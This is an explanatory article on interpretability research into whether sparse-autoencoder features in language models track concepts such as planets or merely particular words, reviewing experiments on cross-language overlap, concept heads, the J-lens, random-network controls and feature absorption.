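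Three short prompts could be a lucky choice, so Lindsey and colleagues also measured sharing across all features. They collected paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For two versions with sets of active features A and B, the measure of overlap is

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. If an English paragraph and its French translation each activated 1,000 features and had 400 in common, the overlap would be 400 out of 1,600, or 25 percent. As a baseline, the researchers compared unrelated paragraphs in the same pairs of languages.

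Overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. This fits a model that begins by reading particular words, works on their meaning, and ends by choosing words again. It also suggests that a planet feature that works in Chinese is more likely to be found in the middle layers than in an early one, such as layer 1 of GPT-2. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the gain was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's short account of the work, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. GPT-2 small is far smaller and older than Haiku, so its word-like planet features may be a poor guide to later models.

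Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) returned to the experiment after its researchers noticed that overlap increased with the length of the text. Longer texts might simply collect more stray activations, or features for position in the text, that any two passages would share. Alternatively, the model might build up a fuller representation as it reads. To test these explanations, the researchers compared first sentences with last sentences. The last sentences overlapped more than the first in translated pairs, but less in unrelated pairs. Stray activations would have produced similar results for first and last sentences, so the findings favour the second explanation. Anthropic asks readers to treat them as preliminary, like results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

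The follow-up doesn't address another weakness, which is that a paragraph and its translation share a topic, not only the particular things they mention. An astronomy feature would be active on both versions of a paragraph about Saturn and probably inactive on an unrelated paragraph about tax, so it would raise the overlap just as a Saturn feature would. High overlap is evidence against features that track the words of one language, but it doesn't distinguish concept features from topic features. Distinguishing them would require a baseline of paragraph pairs that share a topic but aren't translations of each other, such as one paragraph about Saturn and another about quasars.

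Researchers outside the company found something similar in models they trained themselves. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied the mixture of languages in the training text and still found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing in later layers.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, the shared features for largeness often promoted the English words "large" and "big" more strongly than words in other languages, which depended more on additional language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features are multilingual and that English is the default output.

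### Heads that copy meanings and heads that copy tokens

The evidence so far depends on SAEs or transcoders, and a critic might suspect that these tools create the units they find. But similar evidence comes from attention heads, which are part of the model itself. Each layer has several heads, and each head brings its own kind of information from earlier tokens to the current one. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that some heads copy literal tokens and others copy what a word means.

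The researchers found these heads by making models repeat text. A prompt contained a series of random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The random tokens then appeared again, so the model should predict "waxwing" next. The researchers took a single head's output at the last token before the missing word and inserted it while the model processed a scrambled prompt. If this raised the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead, the head had probably carried the whole word. They called the heads with the highest scores concept heads. To find token heads, they used random tokens instead of a word and measured the effect on the next token. The two rankings had little overlap, and concept heads attended to the end of the earlier word, where other studies have found that models gather a word's meaning.

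In Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, removing the concept heads damaged translation and the ability to supply synonyms and opposites, but the model could still copy nonsense. Removing the token heads ruined the copying of nonsense and left translation largely intact. The model could copy English words with either set alone. When the researchers removed 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it. In the same test, Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line. The pattern also held in OLMo 2 7B, but the results for token heads were less clear in the older Pythia 6.9B.

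Concept heads also carried meanings between languages. The researchers recorded the outputs of 80 of them while Llama 2 translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted these outputs while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model still wrote in Chinese, but it wrote the word for "child".

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the same heads to test an old idea about word vectors: if Athens relates to Greece as Beijing relates to China, then Athens − Greece + China should give Beijing.

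1. They ran each word through Llama 2 7B after a fixed opening, such as "She travelled to", and saved the activation at the word's last token.
2. They built a table of weights, L, from the 80 best concept heads. Each head has two tables, V and O, which together determine what it extracts from an activation and adds to the residual stream. L is the sum of the products OV over the 80 heads.
3. They multiplied every saved activation by L, which keeps what the concept heads would copy and plays down the rest.
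4. They computed L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China and checked whether the nearest of all the words in the task was Beijing.

On pairs of capitals and countries, this gave the right word 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the raw activations. It was as accurate as the model was when prompted with five examples.

Some algebra shows why the raw activations do worse. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a meaning m and a spelling s, and that the meanings fit the pattern perfectly. Then

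Athens − Greece + China = m(Beijing) + s(Athens) − s(Greece) + s(China)

Nothing makes the three spelling terms add up to the spelling of "Beijing", so they push the result away from "Beijing". Multiplying by L removes much of s. An equivalent table built from token heads keeps spelling instead, and it did better than L on tasks such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, had already found evidence of the same interference. The largest source of variation among word activations at the start of Google's Gemma 2 2B was mainly word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", which distorted the pattern linking countries to capitals. Removing word length and other irrelevant directions made such patterns much clearer. The method picks directions by how well they tighten known groups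 of word pairs, so some of this improvement comes from the method itself. The concept heads are better evidence in that respect, because they were chosen using a copying task that involved no analogies.

Word arithmetic can't work for opposites, since "possible − impossible" would have to equal "impossible − possible". It also did poorly when many things share one answer, as with national parks and their states. The result concerns 80 attention heads taken together in a 2023 model. It shows that meaning and spelling can be separated inside the model, which any concept feature requires, but it doesn't show that an SAE puts the meaning of "Saturn" into a single unit.

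### Concepts in the middle layers

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens (short for Jacobian lens) takes account of what later layers do. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer alters the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. This effect differs from text to text, so the researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 passages:

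J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(this layer, token t), for t′ at or after t

Here h is the residual stream. The result is one matrix, J, for each layer. Researchers multiply an activation by J and compare the product with every token's output vector to rank the words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model produce now or later. The same procedure without J is the logit lens. The method also gives each token a direction at every layer, which researchers can strengthen, remove or swap for another.

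In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists were mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. From about 38 to 92 percent of the way through, they often contained words that were neither in the prompt nor about to be written. In the last few layers, they showed the word the model was about to write. For example, one prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the model never read or wrote it. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The spelling of the words in the prompt could not have produced "spider", so the model must have derived it from the description. Neuronpedia now offers J-lens lists for open models, so anyone can try the same with a description of Saturn.

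The spider example was hand-picked, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports 50 prompts of this kind, with the replacement drawn at random from the same category. The exchange produced the expected answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the unspoken thing took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than exchanging the answer. This suggests that the model uses the spider before it has the number, rather than that the "spider" direction simply contains some "8".

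If a direction stands for an entity, the model's answers to different questions about that entity should all depend on it. The researchers replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction in prompts about capital, language and continent, and the model answered each question for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40 percent), and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Failures were most common where the original direction was only weakly active, which could mean that the model represents those things in a way the J-lens doesn't capture.

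In another experiment, the researchers made an ambiguous word by blending the starting vectors of two country names in varying proportions, then placed it in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, it was close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. This part of the measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so the lens can't have produced the jump. The model seems to settle on an entity at about the depth where the J-lens lists become readable.

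On a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the J-lens lists contained the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Exchanging the directions for these two English words for those of "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese output from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). This supports the view that meaning is shared across languages, but also shows that this meaning is closely tied to English words.

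Because each J-lens direction belongs to a token, the lens, like Neuronpedia's lists of raised words, can't tell the planet Saturn from a Saturn car. A thing whose name takes several tokens has no direction of its own in the basic method. The paper acknowledges this second problem, and also that a list of active words doesn't show how the model relates them. Combinations of a few J-lens directions make up what the paper calls the J-space. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* cautions that the J-space is only hoped to approximate the model's space of concepts and shouldn't be equated with it.

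The J-space also never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares it to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. In trials that asked the model to think of something and name it, the J-space made up only 6 or 7 percent of the model's representation of a typical concept, but exchanging that part brought the replacement into the model's top five answers 59 percent of the time. Exchanging the remainder did so 5 percent of the time. Other tasks relied on the remainder. When a passage was in Spanish and the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging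 Face website, infers that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact. A planet could likewise have one representation for answering questions about it and another for continuing a sentence about it.

### The problem of selected examples

A dictionary with 34 million features will contain apparent matches for almost anything. Searching it for a clean bridge feature and publishing the best one shows that such features exist, but not that they are typical. Templeton and colleagues say they chose the Golden Gate feature and three others because they had straightforward interpretations. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and call their published cases a biased sample.

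Templeton and colleagues responded by drawing 100 features and 100 neurons at random. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features, which also scored higher on a separate rating of precision. Most features did not closely match any single neuron: for 82 percent of a random sample, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. These results answer the charge that the Golden Gate feature is a rare readable unit among mostly unreadable ones. They do not settle whether features track words or the things words refer to, because a feature for the spelling "planet" would be easy to describe and predict, and would score at least as well as a feature for planets.

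The later experiments depend less on hand-picked examples. The overlap measurement counted every active feature in the translated paragraphs. Feucht and colleagues scored every attention head by the same rule and tested each removal on 1,024 prompts per task. The J-lens trials used random replacements, and the reported results included failures. All three support the claim that models represent meaning apart from spelling, especially in the middle layers. They provide much less evidence about the typical SAE feature. When Anthropic's researchers compared SAE features with the J-space, only a small fraction lined up with it, and low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping dominated the rest. A feature outside the J-space could still follow a concept, so this comparison doesn't show how many features do. Finding out would require testing a random sample of features to see whether each follows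 meaning or wording.

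## The view that features mostly follow words

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from a standard SAE and had a language model judge each one. It judged that only 17.2 percent had a meaning that a simple pattern in the wording couldn't explain. Sceptics would expect this result, because they think a "planets" feature probably responds to the word "planet", a few names or a stock phrase, and that its label overstates what it detects.

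Sceptics can accept that the model itself has concepts. Their claim is about the features that SAEs extract, especially SAEs that work on one token at a time.

### Why an SAE would favour words

An SAE's training doesn't favour meaning over spelling, and both compete for the same few active features. In "the rings of Saturn, first seen in 1610", the activation at "Saturn" can also reflect the token's capital letter, its place in the sentence and the likelihood of a comma. Spelling and grammar matter at far more tokens than planets do.

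Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, use a simplified model to show how the pressure for few active features can favour words. They write an activation as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is a cue, a direction shared by every text on a subject, such as the one for a recurring word. The other part, g, differs from text to text and is spread at random over k − 1 other directions. The SAE has a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each direction. If the penalty is λ times the total size of the strengths, the best solution reduces each strength by λ/2 and sets any strength smaller than that to zero.

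Suppose a and b are both 1, g is spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.6. The cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.7. The other strengths are typically about 0.1, and only those more than three times that size survive. By Ma and colleagues' theorem, less than 0.3 percent of the varying part's squared length is left on average, even though the cue and the varying part contributed equally to the original activation.

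This result assumes that the meaning has no fixed direction of its own. If the model used one direction for planets in every text, that direction would survive as easily as a word's. The calculation explains why SAEs might pick up cues for something as varied as reasoning, but it doesn't show whether planets are a similar case. Ma and colleagues offer the calculation as motivation for their experiments and don't claim that it describes how real SAEs train.

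### A random sample of features

Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from 2026, using the same billion tokens of text for each. Drawing features at random meant that nobody could pick the best examples. For each feature, another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read ten passages from different documents in which the feature was strongly active. The judge knew neither the type of SAE nor the activation strengths. It assigned each feature to one of three levels:

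- Level 0: no reusable rule covers six or more of the passages.
- Level 1: a single rule about form explains at least eight. Such rules include exact tokens, fixed phrases, named entities, markup and punctuation.
- Level 2: a coherent concept or function is the best explanation for at least six.

A feature counted as semantic if it reached level 2 and no rule about form was sufficient by itself. In the standard SAE, 172 of the 1,000 features (17.2 percent) qualified. A token-level SAE that also encourages neighbouring tokens to share features did no better, at 16.8 percent. An SAE trained on averages over whole passages reached 34.8 percent. With samples of this size, each percentage is uncertain by two or three points, so chance can't explain the difference between the passage-level SAE and the other two.

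Some of the other 82.8 percent of the standard SAE's features will have failed because the judge found no rule of any kind, so they can't all be counted as word features. The census is therefore better evidence that clearly semantic features are a minority than that most features follow words.

Its treatment of named entities probably makes the 17.2 percent too low for features that stand for single things, such as planets. A perfect concept feature for Saturn would be active on the planet however the text describes it, and never on the car. But ordinary writing about Saturn nearly always names it, so all ten passages would probably contain the name. The judge would then find that a named entity explains every passage, and the feature would fail. The Golden Gate Bridge feature would probably fail too, since all five of its published excerpts contain "Golden Gate".

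The figure could, however, be too high as an estimate of how many features stand for categories of things. A feature for planets in general might be active on passages about Jupiter, Mars and exoplanets. No single name would explain all of these passages, so the feature would pass unless most of them contained the word "planet". But a feature that responded only to the spellings of eight planet names might be active on the same ten passages and pass as well. A topic feature for astronomy should also pass easily, because the census tests only whether a feature has a meaning, and astronomy is one.

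The judge also received only passages in which the feature was active. A planet feature could pass on ten such passages and still fail to activate on "the ringed giant".

### Averaging over a passage

Mean-Chunk, the SAE that reached 34.8 percent, uses the same model, layer, text and dictionary size as the standard SAE, but it encodes activations averaged over a passage. Wang and colleagues split documents into passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained the SAE to reconstruct each passage's average activation. Because the model was the same, the extra semantic features must reflect information that was already in its activations and that the standard SAE missed. This is the best reason not to infer from the census that the model represents only words.

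An example with invented numbers shows why averaging helps. Suppose a 128-token passage about astronomy contains the word "Saturn" three times. A direction for the spelling has strength 1 at those three tokens, and a direction for astronomy has strength 1 at 100 tokens. The two are equally strong at the token "Saturn". Averaged over the passage, the spelling direction has strength 3/128, or about 0.02, and the astronomy direction has strength 100/128, or about 0.78. An SAE that can use only a few features will use one for astronomy first.

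Averaging also weakens concept features. If the passage also calls Saturn "the ringed giant" twice, a direction for the planet itself would be active at five tokens and have an average strength of about 0.04. That is stronger than the direction for the spelling but still far weaker than the one for the topic. Averaging therefore reduces the influence of individual words mainly by favouring whatever is present throughout the passage. A "planets" feature from a passage-level SAE is less likely to be a word feature but more likely to be a topic feature.

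This should be even more true of Cross-Chunk, another SAE from the same work. It takes the average of one passage and predicts the average of a neighbouring passage, which the model has processed separately. Neighbouring passages may describe the same events in different words, so their common subject helps the prediction more than the exact wording of either one.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the resulting features could be used to match passages from the same document. Each passage had one partner among 749 candidates of equal length, and the two shared very few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the partner in the top five 77.0 percent of the time. In one example about volcanic activity, the two passages had no content words in common.

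The best token-level SAE scored 64.1 percent on the matching test, compared with 0.7 percent for guessing. This is evidence against the strongest form of the sceptical view, because features that followed only particular words could hardly have matched so many passages with so little vocabulary in common. The matches may have depended partly on style or formatting, which two passages from one document often share. The test also used all the features at once, so a weak trace of the subject in each of many features could have been enough.

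### Taking away the cue words

Features that follow words are easiest to identify where a word and a meaning often occur together but can be separated. Sceptics have found such cases in features for reasoning. A model working through a problem often writes "wait" before it drops one approach and tries another, which is called backtracking. A feature active on these passages could follow either the change of plan or the word. Wang and colleagues separate the two with the sentence "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which describes backtracking without using "wait", and the sentence "Please wait by the entrance", where nobody changes plan.

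They used this idea in a larger test of backtracking and four other kinds of reasoning, such as planning and explaining a cause. For each kind, they chose the feature in each SAE that best distinguished it from the other kinds and from ordinary text. They set a threshold that at most 5 percent of ordinary documents would exceed, then fixed both the feature and the threshold. The test used 100 new passages of each kind and two rewritten versions of every passage. One version kept the reasoning but removed the cue words, and the other kept cue words but removed the reasoning.

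Without the cue words, Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66 percent of the backtracking passages. The features from both token-level SAEs detected less than 5 percent, no better than their false-alarm rate on ordinary documents.

Across all five kinds of reasoning, Wang and colleagues averaged how often a feature was active on reasoning without the cues and how often it was inactive on cues without the reasoning. The standard SAE scored 46.6 percent and the other token-level SAE 25.9 percent. A feature that was never active would score 50 percent, because its first rate would be 0 and its second 100.

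The comparison puts the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage, because the rewritten passages targeted the words that activated their features, and the researchers didn't target Mean-Chunk's features in the same way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that someone searching for examples of reasoning will often face text without such words. The standard SAE's score for a document also came from its single most active token, so one stray word could cause a false alarm. When the researchers averaged the SAE's features over blocks of 128 tokens and reset the threshold, its backtracking feature ignored misleading cues 24 percentage points more often but detected 31 points less of the original backtracking. Averaging after applying the SAE therefore didn't match the results of averaging before.

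Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with token-level SAEs on six open models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activity on worked solutions most exceeded their activity on ordinary web text. Then they inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. This raised the activity of 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination.

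Those percentages include some weak effects. The researchers counted increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and they tried several ways of inserting the words and kept the strongest result for each feature. In their main models, 23 to 66 percent of features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

Gemini 3 Pro looked for counterexamples for 248 features that had passed this test, spending up to ten rounds on each. It guessed what a feature responded to, then wrote text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning. It also paraphrased passages of reasoning that had activated the feature. The non-reasoning text counted as a success if it raised the feature above half its highest activation, and a paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 met the researchers' criteria for a reasoning feature. Many responded to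 openings such as "Let's break down" or to academic phrases such as "We are given".

Ten rounds against a capable opponent is a severe test, and many features with good but imperfect precision and recall would fail it. Running the same procedure on the Golden Gate Bridge feature would help show how severe the test is. The paraphrases are the more damaging half of the result, because a feature that represents reasoning should not barely activate when the same reasoning is put in other words.

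The comparison between planets and reasoning is limited because "Saturn" usually means the planet, while no particular word means "reasoning" and "wait" usually has nothing to do with it. If someone inserts "Saturn" into a recipe, a concept feature might reasonably respond, because nothing in the recipe points to another meaning. The insertion test would therefore have to use less direct cues, such as "orbit", "rings" or "telescope". A planet feature that became active on a recipe containing "rings" would resemble most of the reasoning features, which became active when words associated with reasoning were inserted into unrelated text.

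### SAEs trained on random networks

If an SAE's features reflect what a model has learned, they should look very different when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random numbers in place of the learned weights. They drew 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

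The trained and random versions of the larger models had very similar scores, and in Pythia 6.9B the curves overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished trained from random networks with a single layer.

Some features in the random networks respond to a particular word but have labels that suggest a meaning. One is active on "small", and its label describes adjectives of size. Another is active on "papers", whether these are sandpapers, student essays or a driver's documents, and its label mentions written documents. A third is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and its label describes people or entities with authority over something.

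Even in a random network, a token starts from the same vector each time it appears. The layers then change that vector in a random but fixed way, so activations at "small" remain distinguishable from those at other words. This makes it useful to give a word that recurs thousands of times its own feature. The labelling model receives passages with "small" marked and writes a label whose information about the word comes entirely from the labelling model itself. The label then predicts well where the feature is active in new passages because they contain "small" too.

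Heap and colleagues tested this by giving a trained model a new random vector for each token every time the token appeared. Label scores fell close to chance. Features can therefore be readable when a model's weights are random, but not when its tokens lack consistent vectors.

They also give a mathematical reason why random layers preserve this structure. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions out of many, so that x = Dz plus some noise, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

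Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so an SAE can still find a few active directions in each activation. In experiments on artificial data and word vectors, random layers even seemed to make the inputs easier to describe with few features. Heap and colleagues don't settle how much each effect contributes in full-sized models.

Heap and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on chess and other board games, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its meanings already correspond to rare, recurring units. The planets have tokens of their own, unlike a chess idea such as a knight fork, so they are among the subjects where a random network is most likely to produce a convincing feature.

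### What distinguishes a trained network

Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference in how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. They measured the spread by its entropy:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. With a base-2 logarithm, a feature active on "small" alone has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Some features in the trained models were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels, while the random networks' features became harder to label as they spread over more tokens.

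The main reply to the random-network experiment is that random networks can match trained ones on simple features but seem to lack abstract ones, and the average label score doesn't show this difference. Heap and colleagues agree, and say their results don't imply that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features in real models.

Entropy is only a rough guide to whether a planet feature is a concept feature. A feature that responded to the spellings of eight planet names would score about 3 if the names were equally common. A true concept feature for Saturn could score close to 0 on ordinary English text, because nearly every mention of the planet uses its name. As in the census, features for single named things are at a disadvantage.

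Another measure is whether a feature appears again when researchers train the SAE from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs on trained and random versions of GPT-2. Labels for the random version's features could also score highly, but those features didn't recur from one SAE to the next. These dictionaries had 16,384 features for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so different runs may have grouped the tokens differently, and even a feature for "small" might not recur.

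Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features found in trained models recur between runs, and that frequent, semantically clear features recur most reliably. A planet feature that recurs could still be a feature for the word rather than for the planet.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which searches a model's raw activations for features instead of using SAEs, also finds a difference between trained and random networks. None of the 175 features it tested reached the required accuracy in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in a random Mistral 7B. A search without predefined targets found one candidate feature in the three random models, and it was active on an incoherent set of tokens that included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". The paper attributes the remaining accuracy to similarities between the starting vectors, which fits the explanation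 of Heap and colleagues.

### Random features in a trained network

A different control keeps the trained model and removes most of the learning from the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in three ways on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

- They fixed every feature's direction at random and trained only the rest of the SAE.
- They let the directions move a little from their random starting points.
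- They fixed the encoder's weights at random, so that chance largely determined which inputs would activate each feature.

The average label score was about 0.87 with nearly fixed directions, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. Some of the features had abstract labels, such as expressions for future events and deadlines. The table gives the other results for one type of SAE on Gemma, with 160 features active per token on average.

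| Measure | Fully trained | Directions nearly fixed | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of a probe on one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy of a probe on five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Score for editing one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The probes try to identify properties such as a text's language or sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test swaps features between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and the score is higher when the country changes but other facts don't. With tens of thousands of random features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any property by chance. A "planets" feature found by searching a large dictionary therefore also needs to outperform random features.

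The amount of variation an SAE reconstructed was the most reliable sign that it had been trained. Korznikov and colleagues found that this amount was significantly higher for the fully trained version in all 30 of their comparisons, while the one-feature probe and the editing test gave significant differences in 21 and 20 of them, respectively. Heap and colleagues found similar reconstruction for trained and random models, so the measure was much less useful for identifying random networks. Researchers need to run both controls, because a measure that can identify a random dictionary may not identify a random network.

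Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, though. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE rebuilt about 71 percent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The SAEs found almost only the most common directions. The test is extreme, with 3,200 directions squeezed into 100 dimensions.

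These results are less bad for features than the word "random" can make them sound, because the model itself is trained and its activations for similar things are already similar. An encoder that responds only to activations far along a random direction may well select related passages. Even so, only about 30 percent of the features with a fixed encoder had label scores above 0.7.

The nearly fixed directions could also still change substantially during training. Their cosine similarity to the starting direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, had to stay at or above 0.8. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a meaningful direction perpendicular to its starting one, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A feature could therefore move a long way towards "planet"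 within this limit. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

### An SAE trained without the word

The most direct evidence against the sceptics would be a feature that matches a word's meaning even though the SAE never saw the word in training. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) comes close to this. It trained SAEs on the outputs of individual attention heads, using prompts that implied a class of animal without naming it. It then gave the model the name of the class and compared the 32 most active features with the 32 that were most often active on members of that class. The two sets shared 15 features for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles.

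None of these features can have started as a feature for the word "bird", since the training prompts didn't contain that word. They link the word to text about birds, as a concept feature would. But some may be features for animals in general, or for the type of sentence used in the prompts. To rule this out, one would need to know how many of the 22 features that the word "bird" shares with text about birds it also shares with text about fish.

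The same design could be used for planets, with training text that describes each one by its orbit, size and moons but leaves out "planet" and all eight names. If the word "planet" then activated the features for those descriptions but not the features for descriptions of comets and stars, it would be hard to argue that the features followed the spelling of a word.

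## The view that concepts and facts are spread over many units

Defenders and sceptics both judge features one at a time. On a third view, a model could have an accurate concept of a planet without any single unit standing for planets.

The definition of a planet that astronomers adopted in 2006 shows how a model could spread a concept over several directions. A planet in the solar system orbits the Sun, is massive enough to be nearly round, and has cleared other bodies out of its orbit. Suppose a model has a direction for each of these properties, called o, r and c, all perpendicular and of length 1, and adds up the ones that apply. Suppose its output vector for the word "planet" is (o + r + c)/√3. Jupiter has all three properties, so it scores 3/√3, or 1.73. Pluto hasn't cleared its orbit and scores 1.15, and a comet scores 0.58. The word "planet" would therefore get its highest score for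 Jupiter, although none of the three directions stands for planets on its own.

An SAE trained on these activations might learn a feature for each of the three properties but no planet feature. If planets were common in the text, it might learn a planet feature, because the training penalty is lower for one combined direction than for several separate ones, as in the Saturn calculation. So whether an SAE's dictionary contains a planet feature is weak evidence about how the model itself represents planets.

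### A planet feature that is silent on Jupiter

A dictionary can also contain a planet feature that fails to activate in some cases where it should. Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in their 2024 paper *A is for Absorption*. They studied the first letters of words because the right answer is always known. They trained probes to read a word's first letter from a model's activations, then looked for SAE features that did the same job. One feature seemed to detect words beginning with S, but it did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead, and its direction included part of the direction for S. The probe could still read the letter, so the model still represented it, but the SAE had moved it into the feature for "short".

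The same thing could happen to a planet feature. Let p be a direction shared by all planets, and let j and m be directions peculiar to Jupiter and Mars, all perpendicular and of length 1. The activation at "Jupiter" is p + j, and the activation at "Mars" is p + m. If Jupiter is common enough to get its own feature, along p + j, the same penalty favours keeping the planet feature at zero. The encoder can arrange this by giving the planet feature the weights p − j:

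Mars: (p − j) · (p + m) = 1

Jupiter: (p − j) · (p + j) = 1 − 1 = 0

The planet feature now responds to every planet except Jupiter. A labelling model given only passages where the feature is active would probably still label it "planets", because those passages would not show that Jupiter is missing. If 30 of every 100 mentions of planets were of Jupiter, the feature's recall could not exceed 70 percent, but its precision would be unaffected.

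A probe along p would give 1 for both Jupiter and Mars, although someone who saw only this feature might conclude that the model doesn't class Jupiter as a planet. The Jupiter feature's direction would also have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with p, while an unrelated direction would be close to 0. This overlap suggests that the Jupiter feature also carries the information that Jupiter is a planet.

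### Splitting and nested dictionaries

Larger dictionaries also tend to break general features into specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) write that accurate reconstruction requires more features, but that adding features makes each one too specialized to be of much general use. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while a large one might have separate features for corgis and greyhounds. If a planet feature split this way, there would be separate features for Mars, Jupiter and exoplanets, and the category would be represented only by what their directions have in common.

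Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are one remedy. The first few features have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them has to do it, and so on up to the full dictionary. With three groups, the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖² + α Σᵢ fᵢ

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest group. Suppose that this group contains the planet feature, along p, but not the Jupiter feature. If the planet feature is silent at "Jupiter", the first term is ‖p + j‖² = 2. If it is active at strength 1, only j is left over and the term falls to 1. Silence now has a cost, and the Jupiter feature in the larger group needs to supply only j.

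Muchane and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE. Each general feature has its own small SAE, which runs only when the general feature is active, so the activation for a corgi is the direction for "dog" plus a direction for the breed. They trained this design on a billion Gemma 2 2B activations from Wikipedia articles in several languages. It reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE, and its features were at least as easy to interpret.

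One of its general features covers marriage, with separate features beneath it for divorce and engagement. The strongest activations in this family include the Hindi "Shaadi" and the Serbian "svadba", as expected if the features track a concept. They also include "Bridal Falls", a place on a Canadian highway, and a proposed "tie-up" involving the software company Oracle. Features in a hierarchy can therefore still respond to a related word when the text isn't about the concept. A hierarchy also doesn't rule out absorption entirely, because Jupiter could get its own general feature instead of one under "planet".

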